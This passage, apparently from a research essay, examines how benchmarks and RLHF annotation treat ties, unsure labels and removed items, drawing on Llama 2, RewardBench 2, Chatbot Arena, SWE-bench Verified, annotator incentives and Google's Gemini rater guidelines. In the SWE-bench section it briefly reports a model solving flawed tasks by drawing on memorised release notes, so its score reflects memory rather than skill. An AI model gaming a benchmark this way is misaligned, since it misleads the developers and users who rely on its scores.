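| Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |

If each rating covered a quarter of the pairs, the safety model's average accuracy would be 72.9%. Dropping the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs would raise it to 78.8%. The safety model's lead over the helpfulness model would also grow, from 2.6 to 3.1 points, because both models did little better than guessing on those pairs.

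Meta's test set leaned towards weak preferences. The safety model averaged 64.5% accuracy, below its score on the "slightly better" pairs alone. If every pair counted equally, at least 56% of them must have had one of the two weakest ratings. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the language model. They published accuracy for each rating, so readers who agree can check the results for those pairs, and others can still see the overall figure.

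### Removing items without agreement

Most benchmark creators do not publish such a breakdown, and many remove doubtful items before anyone uses the test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of the subsets, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes if it scores the right one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

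For the factuality subset, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the item if the two models' judgments differed. This removed around 30% of the items. Some of them may have contained a real error that only one model detected, and a reward model's score doesn't reflect its ability to detect such errors.

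Agreement between AI judges can also depend on how the question is worded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had confirmed the remaining items, yet it scored only 73.3% on this subset when it was later tested as a judge. The gap may be because the test prompts asked for the best response, or for a rating from 1 to 10, instead of the most accurate response.

The researchers left whole categories of prompt out of the safety subset because people disagree about how a model should respond to them. These included subjective matters, underspecified questions and requests that treat the model as human. The top-ranked reward model scored 96.7% on the remaining prompts. That score covers only prompts where the right behaviour is fairly settled, so a developer who needs to know how the model handles contested requests has to test that separately.

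### Scoring a tie as half a win

Leaderboards based on public votes cannot discard ties so easily, because ties make up a large share of the votes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena in which 30 to 40% were draws. Many such leaderboards use the Elo system from chess. If model X has rating x and model Y has rating y, the expected result for X is

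E = 1 / (1 + 10^((y − x)/400))

After each vote, X's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw, E is X's expected result, and K sets the size of the step. A model that leads by 200 points has an expected result of 0.76, so it loses 0.26K points if it draws. Chatbot Arena's online version of the Bradley–Terry model treats a draw as a win and a loss applied together, which doubles the change, since (1 − E) + (0 − E) = 2 × (0.5 − E). With either method, a draw moves the two ratings closer together, just as a target of 0.5 moves two scores closer together in a reward model.

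The size of the effect depends on the share of draws. Suppose X wins 40% of its votes against Y, loses 25% and draws 35%. Counting draws as half-wins puts X about 53 Elo points ahead, and ignoring them puts it 82 points ahead. Then suppose visitors start asking easier questions, so that half of all votes are draws, but X still wins 1.6 times as often as Y among the rest. X's lead shrinks to 40 points if draws count as half-wins, but stays at 82 if the leaderboard ignores them.

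Tang and colleagues suspected that draws often arise from the question rather than from equally good models. To test this, they went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, though they still had to predict the draws. Accuracy rose for all four rating systems, with an average relative gain of 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. For example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy on votes about images rose from 47.0% to 47.5%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

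They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, since draws were only 4 to 11% less likely among the 10% of votes with the widest gaps.

This last result is weaker evidence than it first appears against treating draws as a sign of similar quality. Under Davidson's model, if equal models draw a third of the time, models 200 points apart still draw 30% of the time, a fall of about a tenth. The Rao–Kupper model predicts a fall of a quarter. If the widest gaps in the data were around 200 points, the votes would fit Davidson's model quite well and Rao and Kupper's poorly. Under Davidson's model, ignoring draws still gives the correct odds between two models.

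The experiment measured how well ratings predict votes, so it does not show how many models would change rank on a leaderboard. It also cannot separate ties from cases where visitors could not follow either answer, because they could choose only the left response, the right response or a draw.

### Treating a tie as an answer to predict

A test can instead ask the model to predict which pairs people will call equal. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposed this for automatic metrics that score machine translations. Researchers judge such a metric by how often it ranks two translations of the same sentence in the same order as human experts. In the 2022 English-to-German data, the experts' scores were tied for 53% of pairs. In three quarters of those ties, neither translation contained an error.

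The usual measure is Kendall's τ, which is based on the number of pairs the metric ranks correctly minus the number it ranks in the wrong order. Versions of τ differ mainly in how they handle ties. The table shows how much this mattered for four of the 18 metrics in the comparison. The annual contest for translation metrics used τ10 in most years up to 2020 and τb in 2021 and 2022.

| Metric | Pairs it scores as tied | Rank by τb | Rank by τ10 | Rank when ties count as answers |
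|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

τ10 leaves out pairs that the experts tied and treats a tie from the metric as a mistake. MaTESe could have raised its result from −0.46 to about 0.15 just by breaking its ties at random.

τb has a different weakness. It is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and the organisers' averages left those sentences out. MaTESe's average therefore covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773, Metric-X did better, at 0.296 to 0.281. Deutsch and colleagues found that they could raise Metric-X's own result considerably by rounding its scores into a few wide bands, because the hardest sentences then tended to drop out. Any test that lets a model avoid items by declaring a tie has this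 loophole.

Their alternative is the share of all pairs that the metric gets right, with ties included:

accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

Metrics that produce finely graded scores almost never give two translations the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count two scores as a tie when they differ by less than a threshold, which they set to maximize the metric's accuracy. Reward models also produce finely graded scores, so they would need the same adjustment.

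This measure also has problems. Because 53% of the pairs were ties, a metric that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%, while the best real metric scored only 60.5%. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also reporting how well a metric identifies ties and how well it ranks the other pairs. The threshold may not work on new data. For Chinese to English, ties rose from 23% of pairs in 2021 to 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for one year worked badly for the other.

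### Accepting several answers as valid

A tie can also mean that a question has more than one right answer. *RewardBench 2* includes a "Ties" subset of 102 such prompts, for example "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored right answers.

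A model that scores "red" 5.0, "green" 4.8, "violet" 4.6 and "brown" 2.0 passes both parts. A model that scores them 9, 6, 4 and 3 still ranks every colour of the rainbow above brown, but the gap between red and violet is five points, while the gap between violet and brown is only one. A language model trained on those scores would be rewarded more for answering "red" every time than for avoiding wrong answers. The subset therefore tests for the exaggerated gaps that Chen and colleagues found in a model trained without ties.

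The overall score is a plain average of the six subsets, so these 102 prompts count for a sixth of it even though they make up only 5% of all prompts. Leaving them out would move Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B from 13th to 7th among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list.

Some researchers leave doubtful items out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on AI judges, drops the Ties subset because it does not fit the paper's setup. It also sets aside 500 other prompts for developing its method, which leaves 1,263 for the test. The paper still labels its results RewardBench 2, so a reader could easily compare them with scores based on all 1,865 prompts.

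AI judges need a further rule because they often give several responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues award half a point when the right response ties for the top rating with one other, a third when it ties with two, and a quarter when all four tie. A judge that rates everything the same therefore scores 25%, the same as it would get by guessing.

Developers usually check an AI judge by asking several people to rate each item, combining their ratings into one "gold" label, and counting how often the judge agrees with it. Raters normally have to pick one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) allows for several valid answers by letting raters select every option they consider reasonable.

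In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Forty accept only "toxic", 20 accept only "not toxic", and 40 find either answer reasonable. If raters must choose one answer and 36 of those last 40 pick "not toxic", the vote is 56 to 44 for "not toxic", which becomes the gold label. If raters can select both, 80 include "toxic" and 60 include "not toxic". A filter that removes comments when at least half of the raters include "toxic" would keep this one if raters had to choose and remove it if they could select both.

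Guerdan and colleagues write the recorded choices as

O = F × E × θ

Here θ is the distribution of the answers people would accept after careful thought, E describes their lapses of attention, and F describes how they pick one answer when they accept several. In the example there are no lapses, and 90% of the undecided group picks "not toxic". But the 44 to 56 split would be the same if 44% of people accepted only "toxic" and 56% accepted only "not toxic". We cannot tell these cases apart from forced choices alone. An AI judge that picks "toxic" whenever either answer fits would lose a point on this comment, although 80% of people find its answer reasonable.

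The researchers tried five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on the public dataset Civil Comments. The model that looked best under the usual check performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. This result comes from one dataset and one kind of judgement, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

A developer could get the same information by adding a "maybe" option and telling people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Like a tie option, it would have to be separate from a "cannot judge" option.

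### How annotators filtered SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was built by removing doubtful items from SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can fix real problems in open-source software. The system reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the fix works. Some descriptions were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct fixes.

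OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the items. Three of them rated each item from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was, and again for how unfair the tests were. OpenAI removed an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, so one annotator could remove an item that the other two thought was fine. A rule like this removes many good items to catch the bad ones. The table assumes that each annotator independently flags 10% of good items and 70% of bad ones.

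| Rule | Good items removed | Bad items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove if any of the three flags it | 27% | 97% |
| Remove if at least two flag it | 3% | 78% |

Annotators flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items because of these and other problems, then chose 500 of the rest. It acknowledged that the filter had probably been too strict.

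GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. If it had solved none of the removed items, removing them should have raised its score to about 50%. The smaller rise suggests GPT-4o could solve roughly 8% of them. This is only an estimate, because OpenAI included as many of the longer tasks as it could in the final 500, which lowered the new score somewhat.

The filter also reduced the share of long tasks. Annotators estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the final 500. This change alone would raise scores, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter mainly removed impossible tasks.

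Many bad items passed even this strict rule. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The review found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. One set of tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description.

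The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best systems had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes that were apparently in its training data. Among top scores, a higher score could therefore reflect memory instead of skill. The audit does not give a flaw rate for the whole benchmark, because the engineers looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail. Tests that wrongly accept bad fixes would mostly be among the other 362 problems.

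OpenAI advised developers to report results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI later audited that benchmark and found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### What a benchmark should publish

The most useful thing to publish is every annotator's judgement on every item, before aggregation. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, together with its instructions to annotators. Anyone who thinks one vote in three should not be enough to remove an item can rebuild the benchmark with a two-vote rule and see which models gain. Where the form offered both a tie and a cannot-judge option, the published data should record them separately.

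Benchmark builders should also report how many items they removed and why, and release those items so that others can run models on them. Even the number alone lets readers work out the range of possible scores on the full set. If a model scores 80% on the 700 items left after 300 were removed, its score on all 1,000 would be between 56% and 86%. If doubtful items stay in, a breakdown of results by strength of agreement, like the one for Llama 2, shows their effect more precisely.

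For tests that include ties, readers need the share of ties, the rule for scoring them, and the score a model would get by calling everything a tie. Without that last score, 60% accuracy on Deutsch and colleagues' data would look much better than it is.

Finally, each published score should come with a list of the items it covers. Scores in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent test results, cover the 484 of 500 problems that run properly on Epoch's systems. A model that solved 400 of those 484 would score 82.6%. Its score on all 500 could be from 80.0% to 83.2%, which is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

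## Does the treatment of unsure labels change what annotators report?

A developer decides what to do with an unsure label after the annotator submits it. If the annotator cares only about money and a sound payment rule sets her bonus, that decision gives her no reason to change her report. Under the multiplicative rule, for example, her bonus depends only on her answers to gold questions, so she earns the same whether the developer deletes her unsure labels on other questions, sets them to 0.5 or sends them to an expert.

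Real jobs can differ from this in four ways. The developer may draw the gold questions from data from which ties have been removed. An unsure label may give the annotator more work or less. Her employer may count it against her in her performance rating. She may also care what the model learns.

In a direct test, researchers would pay two groups of annotators the same, tell each group something different about how its unsure labels would be used, and compare how honestly the groups reported doubt. None of the survey experiments, theoretical papers or workers' accounts below includes such a test. The survey experiments come closest because they measure how people report doubt when doing so saves them work or creates more, but applying their results to comparisons of AI responses is an inference.

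### What a report of doubt earns per hour

Suppose a developer pays $0.40 per comparison and a careful judgement takes 90 seconds. An annotator then completes 40 comparisons an hour and earns $16. The table shows what she would earn by marking every item "unsure" under different rules, assuming a glance takes 20 seconds and a written explanation takes 60.

| Rule for "unsure" | Time per item | Pay per item | Hourly earnings |
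|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay, no explanation | 20 seconds | $0.40 | $72 |
| No pay | 20 seconds | $0 | $0 |
| Full pay, explanation after a careful reading | 150 seconds | $0.40 | $9.60 |
| Full pay, explanation after a glance | 80 seconds | $0.40 | $18 |

If annotators get full pay for "unsure" and don't have to explain it, they can earn $72 an hour by choosing it, more than four times what they would earn by working carefully, so they will use it for pairs they could have judged. Guessing blindly is just as quick and pays the same, but gold questions catch annotators who guess, because about half of their answers are wrong. Gold questions don't catch annotators who choose "unsure", because they never give a wrong answer.

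If requesters pay nothing for "unsure" labels, annotators always earn more by guessing. At $0.40 per pair, an annotator who reads 40 pairs in an hour and honestly marks four "unsure" earns $14.40, whereas she would earn $16 by guessing on those four. This is why Ding and Zhou insist that requesters pay for the unsure option.

Requiring annotators to explain an "unsure" label discourages casual use of it, but lowers pay more for careful annotators than for careless ones. An annotator who studies both responses before choosing "unsure" earns $9.60 an hour for those items. One who glances at them and writes a plausible explanation earns $18 an hour, which is still more than she would earn for honest judgements.

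Adjusting the fee does not solve the problem either. To match $16 an hour, the developer would have to pay about 9 cents for a 20-second "unsure", 40 cents for one given after a careful reading, and 67 cents if the annotator also writes an explanation. But the developer sees only the label and the time spent, so it cannot distinguish a careful reading from a page left open unread.

How a developer handles unsure labels probably affects which of these rules applies. A developer who deletes them may stop paying for them because they go unused. One who sends them to an expert may want the first annotator to note what she found difficult, which adds to her work.

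### How survey respondents avoid effort

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Some argue that it spares people who have no opinion from inventing one. Others argue that it encourages satisficing, in which people avoid the effort of working out what they think. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) tested these views with nine experiments in three household surveys.

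Krosnick and colleagues found that survey respondents with the least education were the most likely to choose "no opinion", as were those who put little effort into the survey. More people also chose it late in the survey, and when they answered secretly instead of aloud. Leaving the option out did not make the answers worse, judged by whether they stayed consistent over time and whether they responded to a deliberate change in the question. If the option had mainly attracted people with nothing to report, making them answer should have added noise. The researchers concluded that offering the option may lose some meaningful opinions.

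Annotators often work alone at a screen for hours at a time. If a developer shows pairs in random order and the share of unsure labels rises through each session, fatigue is a more likely cause than harder pairs.

The comparison has limits, however. The surveys asked people for their own attitudes, which they could usually work out with some thought, but an annotator can't work out the right dose of a drug she has never heard of, however hard she tries. Consistency is also a poor measure of quality in comparison tasks, since annotators can achieve it by following a fixed rule. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) calls for reassessing the survey findings, noting that the data came from face-to-face and telephone interviews around 1990, although it accepts that some respondents do avoid effort.

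A second line of survey research studies answers that create more work for the respondent. Many surveys use filter questions, such as whether someone bought a coat this month, and ask for details only if the answer is yes. Respondents give these details right after each yes in the "interleafed" format, and after answering all the filter questions in the "grouped" format.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, found that when follow-up questions came right after each filter question (the interleafed format), people learned that a yes led to more questions and started answering no. Earlier studies had mostly found more yes answers when all the filter questions came first (the grouped format), but some of the extra yes answers could have come from people who tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Eckman and colleagues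 found less support for that explanation and showed that the grouped answers were more accurate. However, people did not always underreport in this way.

A form that opens a text box whenever an annotator clicks "unsure" has the same structure as the interleafed format. After seeing the box a few times, she may start guessing instead, especially if she is paid per item. Collecting all the labels in a batch before asking for explanations would help at first. But unlike survey respondents, who usually answer once, she returns for the next batch already knowing that each "unsure" will mean writing an explanation.

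The developer could instead ask for an explanation on a random tenth of all items, including those with a clear choice. In the pay example, this adds an average of six seconds per item and reduces the annotator's earnings from $16 to $15 an hour, whatever she reports. If she had to explain only her unsure labels and a tenth of her items were doubtful, she would also earn $15, but she could get back to $16 by guessing. However, with random requests, most of the items sent to an expert would arrive without an explanation.

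### When "equal" is never the right answer

If a developer deletes ties and then draws gold questions from the remaining pairs, every gold pair has a winner. An annotator who answers "tie" on one of them is always marked wrong, while a random guess between the two responses is marked right half the time. If skipping carries no penalty, an annotator who considers two responses equal does better to report that she cannot judge them. Doing so mixes ties with cases she really cannot judge, which the form was meant to separate.

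Gold pairs whose known answer is "tie", the remedy suggested earlier, help only if there are enough of them. Suppose that 90% of true ties look equal to the annotator, and so do 5% of pairs with a clear winner. If ties make up a share g of the gold questions, the chance that an equal-looking gold pair really is a tie is

0.9g / (0.9g + 0.05(1 − g))

When 1% of the gold pairs are ties, the annotator would be right 15% of the time by answering "tie" and 42% of the time by picking a winner at random, so she should guess. Once ties exceed about 3%, "tie" becomes her best answer. If she can also skip, and the payment threshold is 0.75, she should answer "tie" only when ties make up at least 14% of the gold pairs. The error rates are invented, and a real annotator would have to be told the share of ties or learn it from feedback on her answers.

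Deleting ties could also make them look rarer than they are. If annotators learn not to report ties, the next batch will contain few of them, and the developer may conclude that ties are too uncommon to include among the gold questions. This is an inference from the incentives, and the survey experiments do not test it.

Gold questions may also influence what annotators think they are being asked. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have: they may extend the designers' judgements to new cases, provide independent evidence about a fact or about the community's views, or help decide, as representatives of the public, how the model should behave. Coyne argues that checking annotators against the designers' gold labels treats them as extensions of the designers.

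An "unsure" label means different things depending on the annotator's role. If she applies the designers' judgements to new cases, she is unsure what they would prefer. If she provides evidence about a fact, she may lack knowledge that an expert could supply. But if she represents the public and considers two responses equally acceptable, an expert has no better answer to give. Scoring her against gold labels encourages her to predict the designers' choice, even if the instructions ask for her own opinion.

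### Performance ratings and time limits

Many annotators worry more about keeping their job than about a bonus. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. One worker in Texas, at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, said she had to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that did not cover the range of AI responses she had to rate.

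The effect of such a target depends on how the employer counts skips. If the employer counts only answered items, an annotator who is just meeting the target lowers her expected score by answering any item she is less than 97% sure of. A developer who had set the payment threshold at 75% would then get far more skips than intended. If the employer counts each skip as an error, she should never skip, because even a coin flip is right half the time. The same person using the same form could therefore report doubt on most items or on none.

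Only 14% of workers in the survey said their employers' standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. Workers who don't know whether an employer will count "unsure" against them may decide that guessing is safer.

Routing can increase this risk because a second judge reviews the items an annotator marks as doubtful. If the expert finds an item easy, the first annotator may look careless or incompetent, whereas a guess might never have been reviewed. One former worker for the platform Outlier, an expert in business, told the researchers that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. The worker said that instead of handling appeals properly, managers often told workers to raise their average by completing more tasks.

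Skips can also reflect a lack of time. Employers often set an average estimated time for each task. More than 60% of workers said they escalated or skipped tasks at least once in a while because the estimate was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. A developer who treats these skips as a sign of missing knowledge could pay an expert $5 for an item that the first annotator could have judged given two more minutes.

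Some workers said they earned nothing for time beyond the estimate. A worker for Telus, another contractor, gave the example of spending ten minutes on a video and being paid for five. If the annotator in the pay example needs three minutes for a hard pair but still earns $0.40, her pay for that item falls to $8 an hour. This gives her a reason to stop reading and guess or skip as soon as a pair looks difficult. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

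AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may be overrepresented. Respondents' jobs ranged from rating search results to writing content, and the survey did not ask about honesty. The survey is good evidence that these pressures exist, but weak evidence of how common they are or how often they lead people to hide doubt.

### Annotators who want to sway the model

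The workers in the survey took pride in improving AI systems, and some were frustrated that they could not give more nuanced feedback. Annotators who care about the model in this way may be more willing to report doubt if they believe the item will go to someone who can resolve it. If they expect the developer to delete weak preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, they have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. An annotator who is certain that one answer is slightly better must then click "better" for her judgement to count.

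Other annotators may want the model to adopt their views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the way developers collect feedback determines which preferences they observe. With soft labels, a strategic annotator can gain influence by overstating her confidence.

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and the developer averages their stated confidence that A is better. Four report 40%. The fifth is 60% sure and wants A to win. If she reports 60%, the average is 44%, and the reward model scores B higher. If she claims 100%, the average rises to 52%, and the reward model scores A higher. With hard labels, she would have one vote out of five however strongly she felt.

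The quadratic scoring rule would do little to deter an annotator from overstating her confidence. Claiming 100% when she believes 60% reduces her expected payment by 16 cents on a gold question worth up to a dollar. If one item in 20 is a gold question, overstating costs her less than a cent per item on average.

A developer could use the median of the five reports instead of the mean. The median is 40% whether she reports 60% or 100%, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole reward functions. The paper assumes hard labels, but an annotator in its model can still exaggerate across many comparisons by choosing as if she had different or stronger preferences.

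A single strategic annotator can provably make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method. In one example, an annotator who disagrees strongly with everyone else gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. But with k annotators, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit to the annotators.

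The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Everyone else may dislike the result if training follows one annotator, and both options may be bad if it can only choose between two.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that leaves annotators a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It estimates each annotator's reward function separately, takes the median of each parameter, and chooses the model behaviour that does best under a pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so the method needs plenty of data from each person. They do not test it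 on human annotators or extend it to soft labels.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) is closer to the soft-label case because its annotators report probabilities. It proves that a developer can make honesty the best choice by charging each annotator for the harm her report does to the others. In the five-person example, suppose each person's loss is the squared distance between the average and their true opinion. If the fifth annotator reports 100% instead of 60%, she reduces her own loss by 0.019 but increases the others' combined loss by 0.051. If she has to pay for that increase, she is better off reporting 60%.

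The paper suggests that public agencies could impose such charges through taxes, or that AI companies could use negative payments, though crowdsourcing platforms do not allow these.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) reports an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in which groups with different preferences each supplied a reward model. A group could benefit by overstating its preferences to gain influence over training, but under the paper's payment rule, each group did best by reporting honestly. The groups were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether annotators try to exaggerate.

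Annotators who work on a project for months have more opportunities to misreport strategically. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that they can misreport now to gain influence later. One defence is to give more weight to annotators who prove accurate over time. This could discourage exaggeration but, like the agreement scores in Anthropic's project, could also penalise people who work on difficult topics.

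One person's influence depends on the size of the project. At 40 comparisons an hour, someone would produce 40,000 comparisons in 1,000 hours, or about 3% of the total Meta collected for Llama 2. That share could be much larger within a specialised topic. But the workers' accounts are mostly about pay, time limits and job security, which probably affect far more reports of doubt than attempts to influence the model do.

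### When Google told Gemini raters not to skip

In December 2024, Google changed its instructions for the GlobalLogic contractors who rated responses from its Gemini models. TechCrunch, which saw the internal guidance, first reported the change.

According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old guidelines told raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to "please skip this task". The new guidelines said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They instead told raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

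Gemini contractors with no scientific background could once skip a specialised question about cardiology, but a new rule required them to rate the answer. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* says they could still skip only if information was missing, such as the full prompt or response, or if the content was harmful and they needed to sign a special consent form to evaluate it.

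Some contractors objected. One wrote in an internal message that they had thought skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". AWU-CWA and TechEquity also say the old policy passed specialised items to people with more knowledge. The published wording mentions only skipping, so it does not confirm that every skipped item reached an expert.

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also provide useful feedback on style, format and other matters besides the content of answers, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). She said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems work.

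A Google spokesperson also told Engadget that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to assess only the parts they understood. The company pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which checks the accuracy of a model's answers against material supplied in the prompt.

Google's defence is reasonable for qualities that a layperson can judge. Someone who knows nothing about cardiology can still notice that an answer is badly organised or ignores half of the question. But a single overall rating may combine these qualities with accuracy, so a clear and polite answer with the wrong dose could receive a high score. The note about missing expertise would help only if Google used it when analysing the ratings.

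Even if the ratings never entered training directly, they could still matter if Google used them to compare versions of Gemini. A version that wrote more fluently but made more medical errors might look like an improvement. FACTS Grounding might not catch those errors, because many medical questions come without a document to check the answer against.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, and this would suit the Gemini task. A rater could score the format and tone of a cardiology answer and mark its accuracy "cannot judge". Google would keep the feedback it wanted, and an expert would need to check only the accuracy.

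The new instructions also changed the raters' incentives. Raters could no longer skip a task because they lacked expertise, and to report doubt they had to write a note in addition to the rating. Eckman and colleagues' findings suggest that some raters would learn to leave out the note, particularly under a strict time limit. This is an inference, since the news reports do not give the number of skips or notes, or the accuracy of ratings before and after the change.

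The raters' working conditions remained in dispute. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic workers published a letter in April 2025 demanding fairer pay and more job security. That August, more than 200 contractors who worked on Gemini and other Google AI products lost their jobs, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. Many of them reportedly had master's degrees or doctorates. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their conditions.

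The accounts of the layoffs do not connect them to the rule on skipping. But the layoffs may have made raters more cautious about anything that could look like poor performance, including admitting that they did not understand a question.

Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the survey of data workers that September. In it, a worker with a PhD said that recruiters had looked for experts in particular areas of biology, but that people with and without advanced degrees now did the same work. If that is common, some doubtful items may never reach an expert even when the company employs one.
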